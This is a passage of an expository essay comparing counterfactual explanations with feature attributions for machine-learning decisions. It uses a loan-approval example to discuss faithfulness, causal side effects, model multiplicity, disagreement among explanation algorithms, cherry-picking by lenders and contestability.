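The strongest objection is that a similar argument would show that exact Shapley values cannot be wrong either. Suppose our lender calculates them correctly against the average applicant and sends (−2, 0, +4), along with the formula and the baseline. The lender asserts only that the formula gives these numbers for this model and applicant. It calculated the values before sending them, the model is fixed, and values calculated against different baselines cannot contradict each other. If these conditions make a counterfactual true by definition, they do the same for the Shapley values.

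Attributions and counterfactuals are also subject to similar errors. Software may estimate a Shapley value from too few samples, and a counterfactual search may stop before it reaches the threshold. Comparing checked counterfactuals with estimated or misread attributions is therefore unfair. Exact attributions take much more computation to produce and verify, but that does not make them less true.

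Defenders of counterfactuals can reply that people do not read a Shapley value as the output of a formula and can easily misread it, as with the 0 for savings. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no way of reading such numbers is reliable for sufficiently flexible models. The counterfactual "With savings of £20,000, you would have got the loan" needs no such interpretation, because its ordinary meaning is very close to its definition.

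But people read more into counterfactuals too, and many will assume that features missing from the explanation had no influence. Wachter and colleagues warn against this, and their law school example shows why. With the scaled absolute distance, the counterfactuals for the two black students changed their race to white as well as their test scores, while those for the three white students changed only the test score. A white student could easily conclude that the network ignored race, although the black students' explanations show that it did not.

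People may also assume that making a larger change than the counterfactual specifies is at least as good. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that favours people with two to four years in their job but not those with five or more. An applicant told that four years would be enough might stay for five to be safe and be refused again.

So the objection succeeds against the claim that counterfactuals have a special kind of truth, but they still have two practical advantages. One is that a counterfactual's literal content is often what the applicant wants to know, whereas few people want to know a weighted average over subsets of features. In the earlier credit example, the Shapley value of 2 for short credit history was correct, but it was not the effect of any change the applicant could make.

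The other difference is that many mistaken readings of a counterfactual are easy to test. Someone who wonders whether five years in the job would also be enough can ask for the model to be run again with that value. The same query can correct a mistaken reading of a Shapley value, but the answer is a statement about a changed input, much like a counterfactual.

### Whether certainty comes from saying little

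Some of the certainty of counterfactual explanations comes from how little they assert. Wachter and colleagues describe them as "intentionally restricted" to a minimal amount of information that can alter a decision.

A correct counterfactual can leave many decision rules possible. With three yes-or-no features, there are eight possible inputs and so $2^8 = 256$ possible decision rules. Suppose a system acts when all three features are present, and a counterfactual shows that it would not act if only the first were absent. These two facts fix two of the eight decisions and leave $2^6 = 64$ possible rules.

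Suppose that, instead of the counterfactual, we learn the exact Shapley values of the decision, ½, ½ and 0, with all three features absent as the baseline. Only six of the 256 rules produce these values, including the three in the previous section's table, so the Shapley values exclude far more rules than the counterfactual does. But those six rules give conflicting decisions on every input except the two that have all the features or none. We can therefore learn from the counterfactual, but not from the Shapley values, whether the system would act without the first feature.

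In this example, the attribution gives more information about the rule as a whole, while the counterfactual gives a definite answer about one changed input. The better choice depends on whether someone wants to study the rule or know the result for that input.

People can use a counterfactual to make further claims, but these are harder to check. A guarantee that covers everyone, such as Amgoud and Cooper's strong validity, also covers our applicant, but a guarantee for our applicant need not cover anyone else. The table lists several claims about our loan and what checking each one would require without knowing the formula.

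| Claim | What a check requires |
|---|---|
| Some other amount of savings would have secured the loan | One query, if someone supplies an amount that works |
| Savings of £20,000 would have secured it | One query |
| Any larger amount would have secured it too | A query for every larger amount |
| No smaller change would have secured it | A query for every closer input |
| Anyone with an income of £100,000 gets the loan | A query for every combination of savings and years |

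The first claim is the safest, but it gives the applicant no amount to aim for. Amgoud and Cooper make the same objection to some earlier methods, which guarantee only that some change to a feature would work, without specifying the change.

Even a claim that names an amount can be almost useless. If our lender told every refused applicant that savings of £1 million would have secured the loan, the claim would always be true. The claim becomes more useful as the amount falls towards £20,000, but a small error in the search or a small change to the model is then more likely to make it false.

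## How a true counterfactual explanation can still mislead

Suppose an auditor has run our lender's model on all three loan counterfactuals and confirmed that each leads to approval. An applicant who receives them will probably also conclude that the model evaluates people sensibly, that a better-paid job would secure the loan, that the advice will still hold next year, or that the refusal was correct. Each of these conclusions can be false even though the counterfactuals are true.

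### Three ways to turn a nine into a seven

In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) accept that a valid counterfactual has full fidelity by construction, because the model does return the decision that the explanation reports. They show that this fidelity reveals little about what the model has learned.

They trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits, and it classified more than 90% of the test images correctly. Starting from an image of a nine, they used three methods to find a changed image that the network would call a seven:

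- The search proposed by Wachter and colleagues, which stays close to the original, produced an image that is almost indistinguishable from the nine.
- A method that looks for inputs the network classifies with high confidence produced an image that looks as if someone had doctored it to fool the network.
- REVISE, which uses a second model trained on real digits to keep the search realistic, produced something much more like a seven.

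The network gave all three images a very high probability of being a seven. Someone who saw only the third might conclude that the network recognises sevens much as people do, but it also classified the first as a seven, and people would read that image as a nine. The third image looks realistic partly because of the second model, so its realism is poor evidence of what the network itself has learned.

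Altmeyer and colleagues therefore separate plausibility from faithfulness. A counterfactual $x'$ is plausible if it could have come from the real cases in the target class $y^+$, and faithful if it could have come from the cases that the model associates with that class:

$$\text{plausible: } x' \sim p(x \mid y^+) \qquad \text{faithful: } x' \sim p_\theta(x \mid y^+)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Each sample from the second distribution starts as a random input, which is repeatedly adjusted to raise the model's score for the target class, with a little noise added at each step. A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is measured by its average distance from these samples, and its implausibility by its average distance from real training examples of the target class.

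Their own method, ECCCo, searches for the input that minimises

$$L(x', y^+) + \lambda_1 \, d(x, x') + \lambda_2 \, E_\theta(x' \mid y^+) + \lambda_3 \, \Omega(x')$$

The first two terms penalise missing the target class and moving far from the original input. The energy $E_\theta$ is the negative of the model's raw score for the target class, so it is low for inputs that the model strongly associates with that class. The last term penalises inputs that the model could reasonably assign to several classes.

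The table shows results on the California housing data for ordinary neural networks and for joint energy models, which also learn to generate realistic inputs. Lower numbers are better.

| Model | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary networks | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
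| Joint energy models | Wachter and colleagues | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Joint energy models | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Joint energy models | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

For the ordinary networks, ECCCo gives the most faithful but least realistic counterfactuals. Altmeyer and colleagues take this as a sign that these networks have not learned what real cases look like, a weakness that REVISE's realistic counterfactuals would hide. For the joint energy models, ECCCo's counterfactuals are both faithful and fairly realistic.

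ECCCo has an advantage in this comparison because it lowers the same energy that generates the samples in the faithfulness test. Its lead on the digits was also small (0.243 against 0.247 for the method of Wachter and colleagues on the simplest network). The definition of faithfulness also does not suit every model. Our lender's formula separates approvals from refusals but contains no information about what a typical approved applicant looks like. If we applied the sampling procedure to it, the procedure would raise income, savings and years in the job without limit, because more of each always raises the score.

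Feature attributions can also be exact about a model that has learned the wrong thing. But they do not usually include a step that makes the result look realistic, so they may expose such a model more readily. The LIME explanation that gave weight to the word "Posting" is an example.

### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The nine that the network classifies as a seven is one. Freiesleben (2021), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, observes that the same method can produce both counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples, which has led some researchers to regard the former as the latter under another name. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens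 of Adversarial Examples*, show that popular methods for producing the two are equivalent under certain conditions, and derive upper bounds on how much their results can differ.

Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples still differ in how the changed input relates to its true label and in how strictly it must stay close to the original. The first difference matters more for our applicant. An adversarial example must make the model give a wrong answer, whereas a counterfactual only needs a different answer, which may be right or wrong.

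Suppose our applicant borrows £10,000 from a relative the day before reapplying and returns it the day after. The lender's records show (4, 2, 6), and the model approves the loan. The records would be identical if the applicant had saved the money over several years. Approval may be correct for the applicant who saved, but it may well be a mistake for the one who borrowed, in which case the input works like an adversarial example. The counterfactual is true in both cases, but it doesn't show whether savings of £20,000 make someone a better borrower.

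Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, consider counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples formally equivalent and look for the difference in what the changes mean to people. This may explain why a misleading counterfactual is easier to notice in images than in tables. A few altered pixels mean nothing to a viewer, so we suspect a trick, but "£10,000 more in savings" sounds like a good reason even if the model responds to it because of a quirk in its training data. Browne and Swift conclude that satisfactory explanations of deep networks will require ways to interpret their internal representations, which a search over inputs does not provide.

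### When one change brings others with it

The counterfactual on income leaves years in the job at six. An applicant who reads it may start looking for a job that pays £55,000. But taking a new job would reduce years in the job to 0, and the score would fall to 11 + 3 + 0 = 14, leaving the applicant further from approval than before.

Barocas and colleagues use this same combination of income and length of employment to show that features do not correspond neatly to actions. The explanation can also overstate the pay rise someone needs, because a person who waits for a rise in the same job gains length of employment too. The table compares four things our applicant could do.

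| Action | Income | Savings | Years in job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a new job at £55,000 | 5.5 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Take a new job at £85,000 | 8.5 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Stay for 18 months, with pay rising by £5,000 a year | 4.75 | 1 | 7.5 | 20 |
| Stay for just over 14 months and save £5,000 a year | 4 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 20 |

After moving to the job at £55,000, the applicant would need another six years to reach 20 points, whereas staying in the old job with no pay rise and no extra savings would have taken three years.

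The counterfactual on income does not mention years in the job, so the applicant may not know that this feature counts. Barocas and colleagues point out that people change undisclosed features for reasons of their own, such as moving to an employer with better health insurance, and can unknowingly undo their progress. Some combinations of changes are also impossible. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, give the example of medical advice to gain weight while lowering one's body mass index.

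A true counterfactual partly explains what made the model refuse the loan, but a search for the nearest one may leave out other features that would also have made a difference. What would happen if the applicant tried to raise their income is a separate causal question. The model contains no information about that, because it takes three numbers as given, regardless of how the applicant came by them.

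*Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and Garcez, 2021) argues that a satisfactory explanation needs both a counterfactual and a causal equation, or a system of them. The score formula would let our applicant work out how any change to the three features affects the score. To compare actions, they would also need to know how a job change affects years in the job. Most people already know this, but many other actions have side effects that aren't obvious.

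Karimi and colleagues proposed a technical remedy, which Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe as a shift from the nearest counterfactual to the smallest effective intervention. Instead of looking for changed features, the lender looks for an action $a$:

$$\min_{a} \; \text{cost}(a) \quad \text{such that the model approves } x_a$$

Here $x_a$ is the applicant's full set of features after the action and all its side effects. This would rule out the job at £55,000. But the lender needs a causal model of the applicant's life to calculate $x_a$, and a mistake in that model would make the advice false. The lender would also have to know a lot about each person. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because a lender must intrude on people's privacy to give advice that respects their choices.

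Attributions have the same weakness. The gradient for income is 2 points per £10,000 only if savings and years in the job stay the same. Shapley values with conditional masking reflect how features usually occur together, but not what an action would cause. Higher earners may have been in their jobs longer on average, but a person who changes employer for more money would still start again at zero years. Barocas and colleagues make the same criticism of the "principal reasons" that American lenders must give.

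### What a lender would have to specify

*Counterfactuals Without Worlds* (2026), a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes many counterfactual explanations as "not false so much as under-specified". It identifies three ways in which they go wrong. They leave out which alternatives count as possible, they hold fixed features that depend on the ones they change, and they ignore the person and institution that the advice is meant for. The proposed remedy is a "counterfactual contract" with six fields. For our applicant, the lender might fill it in as follows:

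| Field | Possible entry for the loan |
|---|---|
| Contrast | Approval at 6% interest, as opposed to refusal |
| Space of alternatives | Incomes that people in this occupation really earn |
| Causal commitments | The rise comes from the present employer, so years in the job are not lost |
| Admissible actions | A pay rise or regular overtime, but not a second job |
| Stability of the decision rule | The same model and threshold for 12 months |
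| Answerability | The lender must review any refusal of an applicant who meets these terms |

The first field addresses a problem that Barocas and colleagues raise about loans. An applicant who can afford only a low interest rate learns little from a counterfactual that shows how to get a high-interest loan, and may not realise that the advice was for that loan.

A contract like this would have stopped our applicant from taking the job at £55,000. The lender could not be as certain of it as of the original claim, because querying the model cannot confirm that a rise is realistic or that the lender will keep its model for a year. The same six questions could improve an attribution, but the attribution would first need a contrast, and many charts of Shapley values omit even the baseline.

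### When the lender replaces its model

As the previous section showed, if the lender raised its threshold slightly, the changes in all three loan counterfactuals would no longer be enough for approval. A lender may also switch to a model with different coefficients, because several models often predict repayment about equally well, which is called predictive multiplicity.

Suppose the lender switches to a rival model that computes 3 × income + savings + years in job, and approves anyone who scores at least 22. Our applicant scores 12 + 1 + 6 = 19, so the lender still refuses the loan.

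| Changed input | Original score (needs 20) | Rival score (needs 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Income of £55,000 | 20 | 23.5 |
| Savings of £20,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Nine years in the job | 20 | 22 |
| Income of £60,000 and savings of £20,000 | 24 | 26 |

An applicant who followed the advice on savings would be refused again. The change in the last row is more than the original model requires, but it works under both models.

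In *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) tested how often counterfactuals generated for one model still hold for another. Using two credit datasets, they checked the counterfactuals against other models whose error rates were within about five percentage points of the first model's. Two of their methods for generating counterfactuals searched for the smallest change. A third searched for counterfactuals similar to real cases, using an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild real records.

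The third method's counterfactuals stayed valid more often in nearly every comparison, with an exception on one dataset when a linear model replaced a random forest. On that dataset, fewer than about 15% of each method's counterfactuals stayed valid when a random forest replaced a linear model. On the other dataset, roughly half or more stayed valid after every switch. A gap of five percentage points in error is fairly large for models that are supposed to be interchangeable, so models with closer error rates might agree more often.

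The difference seems to arise because the minimal methods leave warning signs in place. In one dataset, people whom the model correctly approved nearly always paid on time. A method that looked for the smallest change often left the record of late payments alone and altered something else, which was enough to change that particular model's decision. The autoencoder's counterfactuals had payment records much like those of the approved people, so other models tended to accept them too, but they required larger changes. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that, with a perfect model of the data, a counterfactual of this kind need not require more than twice the smallest change, but they expect the gap to be larger in practice.

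Like a counterfactual, an attribution describes only the model it was computed for, and a replacement model may rank the features differently. The practical harm is probably smaller, because an attribution does not name a target that someone might spend years trying to reach. For counterfactuals, the lender can either recommend larger and more realistic changes, which improve the odds of approval without guaranteeing it, or honour its old advice, as Wachter and colleagues suggested.

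### Similar applicants with opposite advice

Two similar applicants can get very different advice even if the model stays the same. Suppose another lender approves anyone with an income of at least £60,000 or savings of at least £30,000. An applicant with an income of £41,000 and savings of £10,000 is £19,000 short on income and £20,000 short on savings, so the closest counterfactual raises income. For an applicant with an income of £40,000 and savings of £11,000, it raises savings. Both counterfactuals are true, but the two applicants would form very different ideas of what the lender wants.

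This lender could avoid the jump by advising people to raise both, which is more than they need to do. In other cases no compromise is possible. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove this for two properties that people often want from an explanation:

- Recourse sensitivity: whenever the user has a way to get a good enough result by moving at most a distance $\delta$, the explanation points towards such a result.
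- Robustness: a small change in the user's features never makes the explanation jump. Mathematically, the explanation is a continuous function of the input.

The proof covers counterfactuals because we can write a counterfactual as an attribution, $\varphi(x) = x' - x$, which lists the change to each feature. Under mild conditions on what the user wants, the theorem guarantees a continuous model for which no method has both properties.

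A single feature $x$ is enough to show the idea behind the proof. Let the score be $x^2$, and suppose the user wants to raise it by at least 2 and can change $x$ by at most 2. Increasing $x$ by 2 adds $4x + 4$ to the score, which is enough if $x \geq -0.5$. Decreasing $x$ by 2 adds $4 - 4x$, which is enough if $x \leq 0.5$.

1. For users above 0.5, only a move to the right works, so the explanation must be positive.
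2. For users below −0.5, only a move to the left works, so it must be negative.
3. Between −0.5 and 0.5, either direction works. The explanation can be positive or negative but not zero, since zero gives no direction.
4. A continuous function that goes from negative to positive must pass through zero on the way, and here it would have to do so between −0.5 and 0.5. The explanation must therefore either jump or leave someone without the guidance they need.

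Counterfactuals and attributions fail in different ways. The closest counterfactual always provides recourse when any is within reach, so it must sometimes change abruptly between nearby inputs. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients vary continuously with the input, so for some inputs they must fail to show which change would help. In this example, SmoothGrad gives an attribution of $2x$, which is zero at $x = 0$, although a user there could achieve recourse by moving in either direction.

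Fokkema and colleagues show the second failure with a program that accepts a profile photo if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected photo, darkening the background would have been enough to get it accepted. LIME, with the person and the background marked out by hand, gave every pixel a large positive value, SHAP gave every pixel a tiny negative one, and the other methods gave zeros. A user could not tell from any of these values that they should make the background darker than the person.

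The conflict disappears if the approved inputs form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two approved inputs is also approved. Each applicant then has only one closest counterfactual by straight-line distance, and it changes gradually as the applicant's inputs change. Our original lender meets this condition because its score is linear, but many realistic models do not. Fokkema and colleagues also suggest giving people a set of options instead of a single explanation. The lender with two routes to approval could describe both to everyone, and a small change in someone's circumstances would then change the figures only slightly. If a lender has to choose between recourse and robustness, Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse first. That seems right for someone who needs a loan, since both pieces of advice are true even if a small change in circumstances switches the lender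 from one to the other.

### Whether the refusal was a mistake

Advice on how to get a different decision can give the impression that the first decision was fair. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh offer the analogy of a landlord whose building burned quickly because its materials broke fire regulations. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept no books or furniture along the walls and had installed several fountain walls. This gives the tenants something to do next time, but it shifts responsibility from the landlord to them. Similarly, "with savings of £20,000 you would have got the loan" does not address whether the lender should have approved the applicant as they were. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think their objections also apply to other explanation methods.

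Other people conclude the opposite, that a surprising explanation proves the decision wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, argue that this usually doesn't follow either. They distinguish two standards for a loan decision. A decision is normatively correct if it matches what would happen, so that people who would repay get loans. It is epistemically correct if it matches what the applicant's features warrant, given the true probability of repayment for people with those features and the level of risk the lender accepts.

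Suppose our lender refuses someone with an income of £40,000, savings of £19,900 and six years in the job, who scores 19.97. The closest counterfactual on savings is that the lender would have approved the applicant with £20,000, £100 more. The applicant might reasonably object that two such similar people should get the same decision. If that is right, the lender has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake may be the approval at £20,000, in which case the refusal was correct. Freiesleben and colleagues prove more generally that if two people deserve the same decision and a counterfactual shows that the model treats them differently, some nearby decision is epistemically incorrect, but this does not show that it is the disputed one.

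The intuition that similar applicants should be treated similarly can also be wrong. A lender may have good legal reasons to treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, even if they are otherwise similar.

LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. Suppose it gives income a negative weight, although higher income should make repayment more likely. If the surrogate fits the model well enough, the model's estimated probability must be wrong for someone nearby. Every decision could still be right, for example if the model estimated a 30% chance of repayment where the true figure was 35% and the lender required 50%. The result for anchors again shows only that some nearby decision is wrong. An applicant who is rejected despite meeting a condition that really is sufficient for approval would have grounds to object even without an anchor.

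Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. One is disagreement among equally well-supported models. Suppose 70 of 100 such models refuse our applicant and 30 approve. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong:

$$P(\text{model is wrong}) \geq \min\{P(\text{approve}), P(\text{refuse})\} = 0.3$$

This is a strong reason to review the refusal, but the figure describes a model drawn at random from the set. It isn't the probability that this refusal was wrong, which also depends on the prior probability that the applicant deserved approval.

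The second kind of evidence is an error in the applicant's data. If the lender recorded six years in the job when the true figure was nine, the counterfactual on years proves that the correct data would have led to approval. Huang and Grote note that this depends on luck, because an applicant who received only the counterfactual on savings would not discover the error. Showing people the data the lender holds about them is a simpler and more reliable check.

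The third kind is relevant information that the model never received. A student whose essay software flags for cheating might have dated drafts of it, and our applicant might have a guarantor. A search over the model's existing inputs cannot reveal such facts.

Huang and Grote give counterfactuals a larger role when the complaint is discrimination. A rejected job applicant who learns that they would have got an interview if they had been white, with everything else the same, can demand a review without showing that they would have been good at the job, because their complaint is that race made a difference at all. This does not contradict Freiesleben and colleagues, who consider only decisions that are wrong by the decision-maker's own standards. An attribution for race could raise the same suspicion, but the applicant would still need to show that race changed the decision and not just the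 score.

A few reassuring counterfactuals are weak evidence that a decision did not depend on features such as race or sex. Changing only an applicant's race, or only their sex, might leave a rejection in place, while changing both would lead to an interview. With five yes-or-no features that should not affect a decision, there are 31 combinations of changes to check. Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows which ones are worth asking. The limit is meant to stop people from using the answers to reconstruct the model or infer other people's private data, but an applicant may run out of questions before finding a combination that changes the decision.

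## Disagreement among counterfactual explanations

Our lender could truthfully cite income, savings or years in the job, but a refusal letter might give only one of them. The choice depends on the search algorithm and the people who run it. *Disagreement Amongst Counterfactual Explanations* (Brughmans, Melis and Martens, 2023) examines how much this choice matters by comparing the explanations that different algorithms give for the same decisions.

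### Ten algorithms on forty datasets

The researchers trained a random forest and a neural network on each of 40 tabular datasets with 5 to 168 features. They applied Anchors, SHAP and ten counterfactual algorithms to 200 cases per model, producing 192,000 explanations. Six of the counterfactual algorithms search for changed inputs that resemble real cases, and four search only for small changes.

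One case is a 26-year-old widow in an American census dataset, whom a model placed in the group earning less than $50,000. Nine of the ten algorithms found a counterfactual for her. Here are four of the nine:

| Algorithm | What it changed |
|---|---|
| NICE, version for few changes | Capital gains |
| DiCE | Capital gains and age |
| SEDC | Sex, age, marital status, relationship and two features about education |
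| NICE, version that returns the nearest real case | Capital gains, race, age, working hours, native country and the record's statistical weight |

SEDC's counterfactual for the woman was a man who had never married and whose relationship was "wife". Such a person is unlikely to exist, but the model does change its prediction for that input.

Together, the nine counterfactuals changed 13 of the 14 features, and no feature appeared in all nine. Across all datasets, the average span (the share of features that at least one counterfactual changes) was 62% for the random forests and 63% for the neural networks. The average exclusion (the share that at least one counterfactual leaves out) was 99.6% for both. Brughmans and colleagues conclude that someone who can choose among several algorithms can easily exclude a particular feature from an explanation, and can often include one.

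### How much of this is disagreement

The exclusion figure is weaker evidence of disagreement than it looks, because exclusion can be high even when algorithms agree perfectly. If ten algorithms all returned the same counterfactual, and it changed one of 14 features, exclusion would be 93% because the other 13 were left out. With the random forests, the version of NICE designed for few changes altered 16% of features on average, so it alone would give an exclusion of about 84%.

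Exclusion still matters to someone who suspects concealment, because it indicates how easily a provider can avoid naming a feature. But many omitted features may have had no effect on the decision, so leaving them out conceals nothing.

Span has a different weakness in that one long counterfactual can raise it. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, describe a refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset and observe that switching between algorithms can bring every feature into the explanation. But one algorithm does this alone, by returning a real person from the data who differed from the applicant in all 14 features.

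Long counterfactuals also contain changes that make no difference. In the census example, the nearest real case with the other prediction has a different race and capital gains of $8,614. NICE's shorter counterfactual shows that the capital gains alone are enough, so the change of race was unnecessary. A feature can therefore appear in a true counterfactual even if the decision did not depend on it.

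The average span for a dataset ranged from about 20% to 100%. Brughmans and colleagues found that the number of features and the quality of the model explained almost none of this variation, which they describe as seemingly random. But in their results with the random forests, the span averages 91% over the ten datasets with only numerical features and 41% over the 14 with only categorical ones. This is probably because some algorithms return a real case from the data, and two people rarely have exactly the same income or blood pressure, so every small difference counts as a change. The one clear exception among the numerical datasets is a collection of spam and ordinary emails, with a span of 36%. Most words are absent from most of these emails and so have the same value of zero.

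The type of algorithm also mattered. With the random forests, the algorithms that search for realistic inputs had an average span of 58%, compared with 37% for those that search only for small changes. Realistic counterfactuals tend to change more features, and the first group also had more chances to include each feature because it had six algorithms rather than four. The type of model made hardly any difference to the amount of disagreement. The spans for the two types had a correlation above 99% across the datasets, although the explanations themselves could still differ.

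Brughmans and colleagues found that counterfactuals disagreed more with SHAP and Anchors than with one another. Part of this gap again comes from explanation length. They counted SHAP's seven most important features as its explanation, so at least six of the seven had to count as disagreement with a counterfactual that changes one feature. GeCo, a counterfactual algorithm that tends to change most of the features, disagreed more on average with the other methods than Anchors did. When the models being explained were neural networks, it also disagreed more than SHAP did.

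In the 2024 journal version, Brughmans and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals may disagree more than attributions do. They contrast their results with the 100% agreement that Krishna and colleagues found among attribution methods on the top seven features. That comparison is not evidence for this, because the dataset has only seven features, so every method must have the same top seven.

The experiment shows that the choice of algorithm often determines which features a person hears about. It does not show that counterfactuals disagree with each other more than attributions do, and its percentages partly reflect how many features each algorithm changes.

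### When the lender chooses the explanation

Having many true counterfactuals can be an advantage or a problem, depending on who chooses among them. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative contexts, in which everyone wants the same thing, from adversarial ones, in which their interests conflict. It reports more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in the German Credit dataset. A developer looking for faults in a model can use all of them, since each may expose a different fault. A lender that expects a complaint has a reason to pick a counterfactual that is hard to challenge.

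Suppose our lender also gives men three extra points, and our applicant is a woman. She still scores 17, and the counterfactuals on income, savings and years in the job are still true. There is now a fourth counterfactual, that a man with the same income, savings and years in the job would score 20 and get the loan. If the lender sends her only the counterfactual on savings, the explanation is true, and an auditor who runs the model on the changed input will confirm it. But it gives her no reason to suspect that her sex affected the decision.

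Goethals and colleagues call such an explanation "technically correct" but not necessarily in the user's interest. They say a provider might choose it to hide discrimination, avoid blame, promote its own beliefs or increase profits. For example, a lender that also sells savings accounts might prefer the counterfactual about savings. A lender that doesn't want this applicant to reapply might tell her to wait three years.

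A lender's choice of model affects which explanations it can later give people, even if the lender considers only accuracy. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear model and a random forest on a breast cancer dataset, and both had low error. For the linear model, they found many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, but they found none for the random forest.

Whether an attribution reveals the effect of sex depends on the baseline. Brughmans and colleagues argue that attributions are safer in this respect because they give every feature a number, whereas a counterfactual names only a few. In our example, this argument works if the baseline is the average applicant and half of all applicants are men. The Shapley value for sex is then 3 × (0 − 0.5) = −1.5, which she would notice. But if the lender uses the average woman as the baseline, the value is 0, which is also correct. Bordt and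 colleagues demonstrate the same effect with a toy dataset of two groups, where changing the baseline moves almost all of the attribution from one feature to another.

*A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) notes that methods for advising people commonly rule out changes to features such as age and ethnicity, because nobody can act on advice to change them. This makes the advice more useful, but even if nobody intends it, the search will never show that a different ethnicity would have changed the decision. The paper acknowledges that such recommendations are unsuitable for people who want to contest or audit a decision.

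### What an outside auditor can detect

If a lender does choose its explanations selectively, an auditor might hope to catch it. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, start with a definition. The explanations available for an applicant $x$ are

$$\mathcal{E}(x) = \{ A_f(x) : f \in \mathcal{F}, \; A \in \mathcal{A} \}$$

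Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of models under consideration, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of explanation methods, and $A_f(x)$ is the counterfactual that method $A$ finds for model $f$. If a method makes random choices, each random seed (the number that fixes those choices) counts as a separate method. A utility function ranks the available explanations, for example by how few features they change, and a further rule breaks any ties. An explanation $e$ is cherry-picked if it does not come first:

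$$\text{rank}_x(e) > 1$$

Suppose our original lender's policy is to send the counterfactual with the smallest change, after dividing each change by the feature's typical spread. An earlier section showed that the change in years is the smallest by that measure, so sending the counterfactual on savings would be cherry-picking.

An auditor knows only the policy that the lender states. A lender that wants to send the counterfactual on savings could look at all three results first, then say that it measures money in tens of thousands of pounds, without dividing by the spread. By that measure, the change in savings is the smallest, so an auditor who repeats the calculation will find nothing wrong. Hinns and colleagues call this kind of selective disclosure "omittance".

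They tested how much an auditor could find out with three levels of access. At the most favourable level, the auditor has the model, the code, the random seeds and the stated ranking. In their example, a provider explains a random forest's predictions on census data by running DiCE with ten seeds and secretly avoids counterfactuals that change sex, relationship or marital status.

- If the provider claims to choose the counterfactual closest to the original, an auditor finds discrepancies within the first ten cases.
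- If it claims to choose the one with the fewest changes, the auditor finds none in the first ten cases and eight in the first 100.

Counting changed features is less revealing because many counterfactuals tie. When two counterfactuals each change two features, the provider can pick either without breaking its stated rule. If discrepancies occur in 8% of cases, an audit of ten random cases has a 43% chance of finding none, and an auditor would need 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Small audits are therefore unreliable, but larger ones may work if the provider has stated a definite rule.

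Detecting a restricted search is harder without the random seeds. Hinns and colleagues ran DiCE with many different seeds, once allowing every feature to change and once holding the sensitive ones fixed. In 25 of 100 matched pairs, the restricted search changed fewer features on average over the same 500 people, even though it had fewer options. DiCE stops at the first counterfactual it finds, so the result depends heavily on luck, and ruling out some features can prevent useless changes. An auditor who sees a single run therefore can't tell from the number of changes whether the provider restricted the search.

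These experiments used one dataset, one type of model and versions of a single algorithm. A less random algorithm would make it harder for a provider to hide its choice of explanation, though the provider could still choose between algorithms.

An auditor who sees only the explanations can establish very little. Hinns and colleagues prove that such an auditor cannot detect cherry-picking if the model, the method and the ranking could be anything. The exception is a set of explanations that the stated model could not have produced. For example, no linear model can favour high incomes among women and low incomes among men, so explanations that imply this pattern would contradict a lender's claim that its model is linear.

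Even a perfect reproduction proves only that the stated procedure could have produced the explanation. The lender may still have tried other procedures and discarded their results. Finding one better-ranked explanation proves cherry-picking, but ruling out cherry-picking requires examining every explanation that was available.

### Which counterfactuals support a challenge

Even if a lender fixes a sensible ranking in advance and follows it honestly, a refused applicant may not get the information they need to challenge the decision. Huang and Grote define contestability as giving people information they can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information has to show a possibility of error serious enough to trigger a review, but it does not have to prove that the decision was wrong.

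A counterfactual that helps a person challenge a decision is usually different from one that helps them apply again. Advice on reapplying has to concern something the person can change, such as savings, while a complaint about discrimination concerns features they cannot easily change, such as race, sex or age. Huang and Grote therefore doubt that a single counterfactual can serve both purposes.

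Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, who would have been hired with one more year of experience, which is the smallest change that reverses the decision. He would also have been hired if he were white. By Hinns and colleagues' definition, an employer that always sends the smallest change as its explanation has not cherry-picked, but Kenji will never learn that race mattered. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race even though it isn't minimal. They require that the employer may not legitimately use the feature and that the decision depends on it robustly enough to justify a review. This seems right, because whether race made a difference doesn't depend on how far apart a distance measure places two applicants.

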